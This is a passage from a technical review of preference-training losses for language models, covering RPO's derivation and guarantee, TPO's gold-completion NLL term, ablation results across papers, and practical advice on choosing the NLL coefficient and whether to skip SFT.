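The second step solves the model's problem exactly. For a fixed reward, the best model $\pi_r$ has the form already familiar from DPO, with $Z_r(x)$ as its rescaling factor, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. That leaves only the choice of reward:

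$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

The difference in square brackets is how much the best model would outscore the baseline answer. It is large when the reward function rates some other answer far above the baseline, so this term penalises inflated rewards.

Finally, they replace the reward by the model it implies, using $r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_r$. The $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and the bracket becomes $-\beta \log \pi_r(y' \mid x)$ plus a constant. The fit to the comparisons becomes the DPO loss, as before. The result is

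$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

This objective is DPO with an NLL term on baseline answers and α = ηβ. A reward that greatly overrates unfamiliar answers implies a model that gives the baseline answers little probability, which the NLL term penalises. The theory requires the data to cover the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the chosen completions as the baseline, so in practice RPO imitates the preferred answer in each pair.

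### What β and η control

When the baseline answer is the chosen completion, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\Big[\sigma(\cdot)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is DPO's weight between 0 and 1. In plain DPO, where η is zero, changing β changes the size of the pair's push but not its direction. If moving in that direction lowers the chosen completion's probability, no value of β will reverse the fall. η can do so, because it adds the chosen completion's own gradient and turns the push towards it.

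In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, the rejected completion's gradient overlapped with the chosen one's by 1.2 times $\lVert v_w \rVert^2$. With a weight of one half, DPO lowers the chosen completion's probability at any β, while RPO raises it once η exceeds 0.1. (Over a batch, β also affects the direction somewhat, because it sits inside σ and so changes how much each pair counts relative to the others.)

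### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be a model's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the model that RPO would find by solving its objective exactly, and $\pi$ any other model that one would like to match. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

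$N$ is the number of preference pairs, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$. $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the model $\pi$ and the baseline together, and $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions considered. The bound on how far RPO falls short of any well-covered model shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many preference pairs halve it.

The proof sets β to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and η to a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Before Liu and colleagues fix η, the bound is

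$$\frac{C^2 (1+e^R)^4\,\eta}{8} + \frac{3\,\iota^2}{\eta N} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big]$$

The first part is the error from too much caution, which grows with η. The second is the error from noise in the comparisons, which grows as η shrinks. Balancing them makes η shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the NLL coefficient α = ηβ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. With ten times as many comparisons, α should be about a tenth as large, because imitation here is a precaution that is needed less as evidence about the reward accumulates.

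### How much the premises bear

#### Coverage

The theorem gives no assurance about models that the data don't cover, which is reasonable because no method can learn from comparisons that nobody made. But when $C$ is defined as a ratio of probabilities, it can be enormous for text. If a model's probability for each token is 1.1 times the data's, the ratio for a 300-token answer is about 2.6 trillion, and the bound contains the square of $C$. Liu and colleagues use a less strict definition, which compares a reward function's error on the model's answers with its error on the data. Their $C$ can be moderate if rewards learned on some answers generalise to others, but nobody knows its value for a real model and dataset.

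The KL term also makes the bound looser for one-stage training. The bound grows with the distance from the reference model to the model one hopes to match, and a good assistant is much further from a base model than from a fine-tuned one. Liu and colleagues assume that the reference model has already been through SFT, so their theorem supports adding an NLL term after SFT but offers little support for skipping SFT.

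#### The swap

Swapping the order in which the adversary and the model choose requires a set of reward functions that is convex, or behaves as if it were, so that it contains suitable compromises between its members. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well, one scoring answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, and the other doing the reverse. If the model chooses first, it can guarantee 0.5 on average by giving each answer half the time. If the adversary chooses first, the model can score 1 by giving whichever answer the chosen function favours, but always giving answer a would score 0 if the second function were the true one. Adding the average of the two functions to the set removes the difference between the two orders, because an adversary choosing first can then pick the average, under which the model scores 0.5 whichever answer it gives.

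Linear reward functions have this property, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because there may be no network of that size that computes the average of two others. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with an NLL term can fail to achieve any guarantee based on single-model coverage. Their version imitates answers from the reference model, which also supplies the preference data, so the setting differs slightly from the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their result is still a serious objection to the word "provably" in the RPO paper's title, because language models do not satisfy the convexity condition.

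Replacing the reward with a model also has limits. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an implicit condition behind this step fails, the best model for RLHF doesn't minimise the DPO loss, because widening the gap between the two completions would lower the loss further.

#### The constants

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 when $R$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. When $R$ is 1, even the best answer beats the worst only 73 per cent of the time, which is too low for many prompts. With $R = 5$, 60,000 comparisons, and very generous values of 1 for both $C$ and ι, the bound is about 112, although the true gap can't exceed 5. Barla and colleagues note that theorists suspect some exponential dependence on $R$ is unavoidable when training on fixed data. For a finite list of prompts and answers, they restate Liu and colleagues' result as requiring a number of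 comparisons proportional to $C^4 e^{4R}$. Barla and colleagues' own method requires $C e^{R}$, but has a worse dependence on the number of possible answers.

The theorem is therefore best read as describing how the gap shrinks, and it can't predict how well a particular training run will do.

### What carries over to TPO

The derivation gives exactly TPO's loss, with α = ηβ, when the reference model is uniform and gold completions are the baseline. This provides the missing justification for the gold term.

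The guarantee carries over to TPO much less well. The KL term measures the distance from a good model to uniformly random text, which is around 3,400 for 300-token answers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. With 60,000 comparisons, this term alone adds about 14 to the bound, more than any plausible range of rewards. The theory also requires the comparisons to cover the baseline answers. TPO's gold completion is not part of the preference pair, so the loss does not compare it with anything. Some coverage may remain because all three completions come from the same pool, but it is weaker than in RPO, where the baseline answer is one of the two in each pair.

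The size of α is a further problem. Saeidi and colleagues' settings for base models, α = 1 and β = 0.01, imply η = 100 with a summed NLL and about 0.33 with an average over 300 tokens. In the example with 100 comparisons, again without the KL penalty, the best model always gives answer a at η = 0.05. At η = 0.33 it gives answer a 75 per cent of the time and the baseline answer otherwise. At η = 100 it gives answer a only 0.25 per cent of the time, although three judges in four prefer it to the baseline. With a summed NLL, TPO would be so conservative that the comparisons would hardly affect the result.

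A fixed α is also inconsistent with the theorem, in which α shrinks as the dataset grows. If α = 1 were right for 10,000 comparisons, about 0.17 would be right for 60,000. A term that replaces SFT has to teach the model to answer prompts, and a larger dataset is no reason to weaken that term. The theory justifies imitation as a safeguard against bad reward estimates, which is a different purpose from SFT's.

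Other researchers also treat the term as a safeguard. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 for an NLL term on the chosen completion. The range ended at 0.5 because that made the NLL term about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and the researchers did not want imitation to dominate. A coefficient of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers.

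### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two open chat models, both called Zephyr, with the NLL term (RPO) and without it (DPO). The first starts from Mistral-7B after SFT on about 200,000 dialogues and is trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The second starts from Gemma-7B after SFT on about 10,000 examples and is trained for two epochs on a mixed dataset of roughly 7,000 pairs. For each model, both runs used the same starting checkpoint, data, learning rate and β.

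For the first comparison, the models answered 200 held-out prompts that were not used to choose η. GPT-4 judged the answers in random order. Liu and colleagues then removed unusable verdicts, which left 150 prompts. All rows except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Test | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RPO | Gemma: SFT | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against SFT model | – | 77.3 | 79.0 | – | 67.3 | 71.7 |
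| MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.7 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 7.2 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

RPO is ahead of DPO in every row, but most of the improvement over SFT comes from the preference loss. In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56 per cent of the time in the Mistral series and 54 per cent in the Gemma series. With 150 prompts, chance can easily produce such figures. The length-adjusted lead in the Gemma series is 0.15 points, equivalent to about one of the 805 questions. Each model comes from a single training run, so the consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any one difference.

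A separate experiment tested the Gemma series on mathematics, reasoning and coding. It used an NLL term averaged over the chosen answer's tokens, with a coefficient of 0.2.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC, easy science questions | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC, hard science questions | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
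| MBPP, with stricter tests | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The gain on GSM8K is about 61 of 1,319 questions, which is probably too large to be sampling error, although another training run might give a different figure. DPO had not improved the GSM8K score, so the imitation term seems to have added something that the preference comparisons didn't.

The strength of the term in the main experiments is unclear. Liu and colleagues set η = 0.005 for both series, although the theory implies a value about three times larger for the smaller dataset, other things being equal. A table of settings lists "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05, probably a misprint for β. If the code followed the formula, α was ηβ = 0.00005 in the Mistral series, which would strengthen the initial push on the chosen completion by only 1 per cent. Yet the chosen completions ended with clearly higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO.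 The code may instead have used 0.005 as α itself, which would double the initial push.

Liu and colleagues take those higher log-probabilities as evidence that RPO reduces overoptimisation, because an overrated poor answer would take probability from good ones. But likelihood displacement can also be harmless. The reported gains fit the theory, though they would also be expected if the NLL term merely prevented likelihood displacement. A more direct test would track the quality of the models' answers over many epochs to see whether RPO prevents the decline seen with DPO.

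The theory extends to new kinds of prompt, but the bound is multiplied by how much more common a prompt is in the new setting than in training. Liu and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the prompts to check for overlap, and found that the benchmarks overlapped with the training data. This check is weak because the plots show only two of 1,536 dimensions.

### Other forms of pessimism

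Huang and colleagues argue that DPO's KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster as an answer's probability rises above its reference level. This replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. If the weaker answer stays at its reference probability and β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 raises the better answer's probability to about 9 times its reference level, compared with about 22,000 times under DPO. χPO's guarantee is based on single-model coverage and doesn't need convexity. But the method relies on the reference model's probabilities, so TPO couldn't adopt it directly.

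The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, which isn't true of UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues make a similar objection to RPO, whose baseline has to be well covered by the data. That objection is weaker, because the NLL term needs only examples of chosen answers, which the dataset contains. Barla and colleagues' alternative, PEPO, trains several small DPO adapters on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them give reasonable probability. Disagreement between adapters is a sign that the data contain little information about an answer. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with each method at its best epoch.

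| Starting model | DPO with NLL term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 69.7 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 72.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |

The NLL term comes last in both rows, and the Mistral difference is large compared with the reported standard errors of under two points. The ranking could depend on how well Barla and colleagues tuned the competing methods. PEPO's proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and the method needs all of its adapters to generate text. No DPO-like method yet has a comparable guarantee for general models when the source of the data is unknown.

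Several other methods measure or limit the uncertainty left by the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings of the answers as well as comparisons, and obtains some guarantees from single-model coverage. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) sets aside part of the data to calibrate its pessimism, so its bound holds even if the initial reward estimate is poor. *Stable Preference Optimization* stays closer to the NLL term. It penalises only the amount by which the imitation loss exceeds the lowest value attainable by adjusting part of the model's parameters, so the penalty is zero at the SFT optimum.

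A theoretical guarantee does not ensure good behaviour in practice. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), earlier experiments found that IPO, which also has theoretical protection against overoptimisation, deteriorates much as DPO does once the model moves far enough from its reference. Conservative training on fixed data may also make a model more prone to exploit flaws in the reward during subsequent online training, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues. That paper varies conservatism through DPO's β and does not test whether an NLL term has the same effect.

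## What the ablations show and how large α should be

The best evidence that the NLL term improves preference training comes from experiments on maths problems. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran DPO with and without the term on the same preference pairs. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, an instruct model, and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from the GSM8K training set. They paired solutions that reached the right final answer with ones that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They applied the NLL term to the correct solution in each pair, averaged it over the solution's tokens, and set α = 1. They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

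| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the supervised likelihood term to DPO raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, both far too large to be sampling error. The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge is about 23 questions out of 1,172 and could be chance.

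Plain DPO is the case α = 0, and SFT on the chosen solutions roughly corresponds to a very large α. The combined loss beats both on all three tests, though it beats SFT by less than a point on MATH. Its gain over the untrained model is at least as large as the gains from DPO and SFT added together. On GSM8K, DPO gained 6.2 points, SFT gained 9.6 and the combined loss gained 17.5, while running SFT and then DPO gained only 4.7. Imitating the same solutions therefore helped much more during preference training than before it.

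Pang and colleagues also tried the combined loss after SFT on the chosen solutions, and GSM8K accuracy was again 73.1. That round of SFT was unnecessary once the loss contained the NLL term. But the model had already learned to follow instructions before this extra round on mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a base model could skip SFT.

The paper's headline figure of 81.6 per cent on GSM8K comes from four rounds of training, each on new solutions from the latest model. The comparison with plain DPO covers only the first round, so it doesn't show how much the term contributed to the later gains. Pang and colleagues chose α and β for their own method, and more tuning might have helped plain DPO too.

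The term achieved this with a small weight. With β = 0.1 and 200-token solutions, its initial weight on each token was about a tenth of DPO's.

### What the log-probabilities did

On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, especially after SFT, while DPO with the NLL term raised it. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every DPO run, with or without the term, so a developer tracking only the gap would not have seen whether the chosen solutions' log-probability rose or fell.

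SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much. This is unsurprising, since a wrong solution often shares its format and most of its steps with a right one. Pang and colleagues suggest that this rise is why SFT alone did worse than the combined loss. SFT on the human-written solutions in the dataset barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions.

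However, likelihood displacement doesn't explain all the results. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions' log-probabilities rose slightly on both ARC-Challenge and MATH, yet accuracy improved by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and not at all on MATH.

Later work supports parts of this account. *MaPPO* (2025) collects several analyses in which DPO lowers the likelihood of preferred answers, and proposes softening the push against the rejected answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT with DPO on Ministral-8B, using the same legal data and training budget. It measures how often the model gives the better of two answers the higher log-probability. On one test set, the untrained model scored 56.8 per cent, SFT 60.3 and DPO 72.7. On another, the scores were 56.4, 58.3 and 91.7. The paper's explanation is that the SFT loss does not discourage the model from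 also raising the probability of the worse answer. But DPO directly trains the quantity this test measures, and the comparison does not include a combined loss.

### Newer models and other data

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weak at mathematics by later standards, so the 11-point gain may not carry over to current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a recent model. The closest results already described are mixed. Adding the term to DPO raised the GSM8K score by 4.6 points in Liu and colleagues' Gemma run but lowered it by half a point in Cho and colleagues' run on a small Qwen model.

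Those two runs used preference data that wasn't specific to mathematics, whereas Pang and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect solutions to the problems they cared about. Almost all of their solutions came from the model itself, so it already gave both completions in a pair a fairly high probability before training. They say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when other models write the training answers.

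*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the term on such data in an ablation, adding it to DPO for a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through SFT, with UltraFeedback as the preference data. At the best coefficient, 0.03, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.3 to 26.1 per cent, while the unadjusted win rate stayed at 21.9 per cent. The share of held-out pairs in which the better answer had the higher log-probability rose from 55.9 to 56.3 per cent.

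Even this small gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best of five coefficients by their scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and then reported the result on the same benchmark. Their own method, HyPO, ignores the reference model's preference on pairs which that model ranks wrongly. It gained more without using an NLL term, with win rates of 28.8 per cent adjusted for length and 28.5 per cent unadjusted.

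### Better mathematics, weaker chat

The clearest evidence against the term comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using their reference-free loss, with and without an NLL term on the chosen answer. The term cut the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent but raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1. Before this training, the model had scored 26.0 and 68.7. The term therefore removed a bit under half of the improvement in chat and prevented about two-thirds of the drop in mathematics. The paper doesn't give the term's coefficient, so a smaller one might have given a better trade-off.

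The pattern recurs in the same paper's comparison of nine preference methods from four starting points. Four include an imitation term: CPO, ORPO and two older ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The other five do not: DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length. The table gives each group's average score.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K, imitation term | GSM8K, no imitation term | AlpacaEval, imitation term | AlpacaEval, no imitation term |
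|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after SFT | 28.1 | 28.4 | 25.5 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3, after SFT | 46.3 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7 | 66.2 | 51.9 | 28.9 | 39.0 |

Methods with an imitation term have lower win rates in every row of the table, but on Llama 3 they preserve mathematical performance much better. On Mistral this advantage is small or absent, and one model fell to 4.8 on GSM8K after training with RRHF, which has an imitation term. The two groups of methods also differ in other ways, so this table is weaker evidence than the direct SimPO comparison.

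The loss of mathematical ability that an NLL term could prevent depends on how it is measured. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* also reports GSM8K scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were 74.8 before training, 73.5 after DPO and 71.3 after SimPO. In the *SimPO* paper's main comparison, DPO lowered the same model's score by almost 19 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that mismatched chat templates may account for some of the losses they measured. With Gemma-2-9B, they found that SimPO greatly improved chat performance and preserved mathematical ability without any NLL term.

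A lower learning rate may also protect mathematics performance better than the NLL term does. The table below shows Meng and colleagues' learning-rate runs alongside the NLL run. The zero-shot test gives the model no worked examples and the five-shot test gives it five, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Change in GSM8K, five-shot | Change in GSM8K, zero-shot |
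|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | −13.0 | −21.1 |
| SimPO with NLL term | 41.4 | −4.6 | – |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | – | −1.5 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | – | −0.6 |

Halving the learning rate kept more of the chat improvement than the NLL term did, and apparently more of the mathematics performance. One possible reason is that, in this setup, the term mainly limited how far the model moved from its starting point. If so, lowering the learning rate, which every developer has to choose anyway, is an alternative to adding the term.

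SimPO's loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas TPO's preference loss sums them. Meng and colleagues also tried SimPO without the averaging, which is close to CPO without its NLL term, except that SimPO requires a margin between the two answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this version scored 11.9 against CPO's 9.8 with the Mistral model after SFT, but 19.1 against CPO's 23.8 with the Mistral instruct model. So for a summed preference loss like TPO's, it is unclear even whether the NLL term helps or hurts chat performance.

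### Training on reversed preferences

Saeidi and colleagues tested how wrong preference labels affect TPO. Using 40,000 examples, they swapped the chosen and rejected completions in half of the pairs, then in all of them, but left the gold completions correct. DPO started from a model fine-tuned on those same gold completions, while TPO started from the base model and used them during preference training. With every pair reversed, DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero. TPO's scores declined across the benchmarks but remained acceptable, which Saeidi and colleagues attribute to the gold term.

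They are probably right about the cause, but "robustness to noise" is a generous description of the result. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and the model can't tell which ones. The preference loss is then lowest when the gap Δ between the better and the worse completion satisfies

$$\beta\,\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 20 per cent of labels wrong, the best gap is about 14, at β = 0.1. With half of them wrong, it is zero because the pairs carry no information about which completion is better. With all of them wrong, the loss keeps falling as the model comes to prefer the worse completion more strongly. The labels are then consistently reversed rather than noisy, so a method that learns well from pairs should learn the reversed preference. A method can therefore pass this test just because it learns little from its pairs.

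With TPO's settings, the gold term may explain much of its robustness to wrong preference labels. If the software sums the NLL over tokens, the gold term far outweighs the preference pair, and TPO would be close to SFT on clean data whatever the labels were. If it averages, the two have similar weight, and the robustness would be more impressive. The pairs had some influence, since TPO's scores fell when the labels were wrong. Training the same base model with the preference loss switched off would show how much. If that model matched TPO trained on correct labels, the pairs would be contributing nothing.

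The anchor does seem to provide some protection, though. The rejected completions in this dataset are ordinary answers that GPT-4 scored about a point below the gold ones, so learning to prefer them shouldn't destroy a model's arithmetic. DPO's GSM8K score of zero suggests that its outputs broke down altogether, perhaps because probability moved to strings outside the data. An NLL term can prevent that kind of failure.

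This protection helps a developer who trusts their demonstrations but doubts their comparisons. It would be weaker in TPO's usual setup, where one judge ranks all the answers to a prompt. A judge that confuses the chosen and rejected completions will sometimes pick the wrong gold completion too, and the test did not include that kind of error.

### Published values of α

Published coefficients can't be compared directly, because the same α gives the NLL term a different relative weight under different losses. The last column of the table gives the NLL term's weight on each token, divided by the preference loss's initial weight on each chosen token. This ratio assumes 300-token completions, an NLL averaged over tokens, and chosen and rejected completions that start out about equally likely. If the software sums the NLL instead, the ratio is 300 times larger.

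| Experiment | Starting model | β | α | Relative weight of NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, DPO | instruct | 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch*, DPO | after SFT | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 or 0.002 |
| Xu and colleagues, CPO | fine-tuned for translation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, TPO | base | 0.01 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, TPO | instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
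| Saeidi and colleagues, TPO-L | Mistral base | 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Only Pang and colleagues state that they averaged the NLL over tokens. *Mitigating Mismatch* gives a summed formula but reports that the NLL term was about as large as the DPO loss when the coefficient was 0.5. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the NLL before weighting must have been around 1.4. That is plausible as a per-token average but far too small for a sum over a whole answer, so the code evidently averaged. It remains unclear whether CPO and TPO summed or averaged.

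If those two also averaged, the runs agree more than their coefficients, which range from 0.03 to 1, suggest. In every run that began with a fine-tuned model, the supervised term started with less than a tenth of the preference loss's weight. TPO on base models is the exception. However, the three-loss recipe in Hugging Face's DPO documentation gives the supervised term the largest coefficient of the three.

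Pang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.25 to 2, whereas *Mitigating Mismatch* stopped at 0.5, so the two searches barely overlap. Meng and colleagues tried 0.1 to 10 for RRHF and SLiC-HF. In their formula for ORPO, the coefficient multiplies the preference part of the loss instead of the imitation part, so a larger value means less imitation, and anyone reusing a published value needs to check which part it multiplies.

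### Why an instruct model needs less

Saeidi and colleagues found in their own sweep that TPO worked best with α between 0.05 and 1 and β between 0.01 and 0.1. Instruct models did best at α = 0.05, the bottom of that range. They reason that extensive supervised fine-tuning has already regularised instruct models well, so a strong NLL term would hold them back.

The gradient suggests a more specific reason. The NLL term pushes strongly on improbable tokens, which can teach a base model the answer format, but an instruct model already has that format. Much of the remaining push is on wording, where the gold completion is only one of many good choices, so a large α would mostly train the model to copy that wording.

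The quality of the gold completions also matters, since an instruct model may already write better answers than the ones it is trained to imitate. According to Saeidi and colleagues, the answers in their instruct experiment came from a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 200,000 open dialogues. Meng and colleagues measured 46.3 on GSM8K for a model of that kind and 68.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But their own account implies that the instruct model generated the data. In that case the gold completions were the better of its own samples, and it had less to learn from copying them.

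There is still little evidence for a rule based on the starting model. Saeidi and colleagues' instruct runs also used a different dataset, a larger batch and twice the learning rate. For TPO-L on the Mistral base model, they set α to 0.05 at three of the four dataset sizes, with a much larger β. If the NLL was averaged, the imitation term's weight on each token was only 3 per cent of the preference loss's initial weight, although that model had never been through SFT. The appropriate α evidently depends on the preference loss as much as on the model.

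### Choosing α in practice

It is easier to choose a relative weight first and work back to α. Let ρ be the desired weight of the NLL term on each token relative to the preference loss at the start of training. For DPO or TPO, with completions of $|y|$ tokens,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\rho\,\beta\,|y|}{2}\ \text{(averaged NLL)}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\rho\,\beta}{2}\ \text{(summed NLL)}$$

For ρ = 0.1 and 300 tokens, an averaged NLL needs α = 1.5 at β = 0.1 and α = 0.15 at β = 0.01. A summed NLL needs α = 0.005 and α = 0.0005 at the same two values of β. For a fine-tuned model, the published runs suggest trying values of ρ from about 0.01 to 0.1. A base model that has to learn the answer format probably needs a larger ρ.

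If α is too small, the displacement seen on GSM8K can occur. If it is too large, training turns into SFT, so rejected completions become more likely along with chosen ones and the comparisons are wasted. Log-probabilities on held-out examples help distinguish these two problems if the developer averages them over tokens and records them separately for the gold, chosen and rejected completions.

| What the held-out log-probabilities do | Likely cause | Response |
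|---|---|---|
| Gold and chosen both fall | displacement, which may be harmless | read samples, and raise α if they have become worse |
| Chosen and rejected rise together and the gap barely changes | imitation dominates | lower α |
| Gold rises on training prompts but not on held-out ones | memorisation | lower α or stop earlier |
| Gold rises while chosen falls | probability is moving to the better answer | leave α alone if samples are good |

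These curves can narrow the range of α but can't select the best value, because *AIPO* improved while the probability of its chosen answers fell, and plain DPO failed to help on MATH even though the probability of the chosen answers rose. Choosing α requires scores on the tasks the model is meant to do, using questions held out from the benchmark the developer will report. The term can help mathematics and hurt chat in the same run, so a search that scores only one of them will give a misleading result.

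The search should also include a run with α = 0 and a run on the gold completions alone. If the combined loss doesn't beat both, one of its two parts isn't improving the result. If an already fine-tuned model loses mathematical ability, a lower learning rate is worth trying before a larger α.

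## Whether training in one stage matches SFT followed by DPO

SFT prepares a model for preference training by making good answers probable. The argument for dropping the SFT stage is that an NLL term on gold completions in the preference loss also makes them probable, so a separate stage is redundant. Saeidi and colleagues draw this conclusion for TPO, and add that a separate SFT step can even hurt.

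The argument leaves out some of what a separate SFT stage does. The gold term can plausibly teach a base model the answer format, and TPO doesn't need SFT to supply a reference model. But developers often use the SFT model to write the answers that judges compare, and one-stage training needs those comparisons before it starts. SFT can also build skills from demonstrations for any prompt, whereas TPO learns only from prompts with three ranked answers.

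The argument also doesn't account for how much each method raises the probability of good answers. TPO's learning rate is far below the usual rate for SFT, and raising it may not work. In an earlier version of the TPO paper, the model failed to converge at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate that Wang and colleagues used for an ordinary SFT stage. A loss that also lowers the probability of rejected answers may not converge at learning rates that work for imitation alone.

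Order could matter too. After SFT, preference training refines answers the model might give, whereas in one-stage training the preference loss applies from the first update, when a base model would rarely write either answer in a preference pair.

### A task where the argument holds

SFT is redundant on some tasks, even without an NLL term. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They used the correct label as the chosen completion and the wrong label as the rejected one.

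| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Each figure is the best epoch of a single run, so the order of the four means little. DPO without SFT evidently works here, and the reason is simple. With only two labels, the wrong one has probability $1 - p_w$, where $p_w$ is the probability of the right one. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, so it becomes

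$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\right)$$

At β = 1 this is $-\log p_w$, the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used β = 0.2, which changes how steep the loss is but not where it is lowest. Likelihood displacement is impossible because any probability that the wrong label loses goes to the right one.

The same guarantee does not hold for open-ended text. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, but always ran SFT before DPO. DPO raised the score for overlap with the original text by at most 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds.

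### TPO from a base model

The main evidence for TPO comes from experiments in which Saeidi and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3-8B on 5,000 to 40,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained the two-stage model with SFT on the gold completions and then DPO on the preference pairs, so both methods used the same texts.

| Prompts | GSM8K: SFT | GSM8K: SFT, then DPO | GSM8K: TPO | MMLU: SFT | MMLU: SFT, then DPO | MMLU: TPO |
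|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.5 | 32.9 | 51.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| 20,000 | 20.3 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
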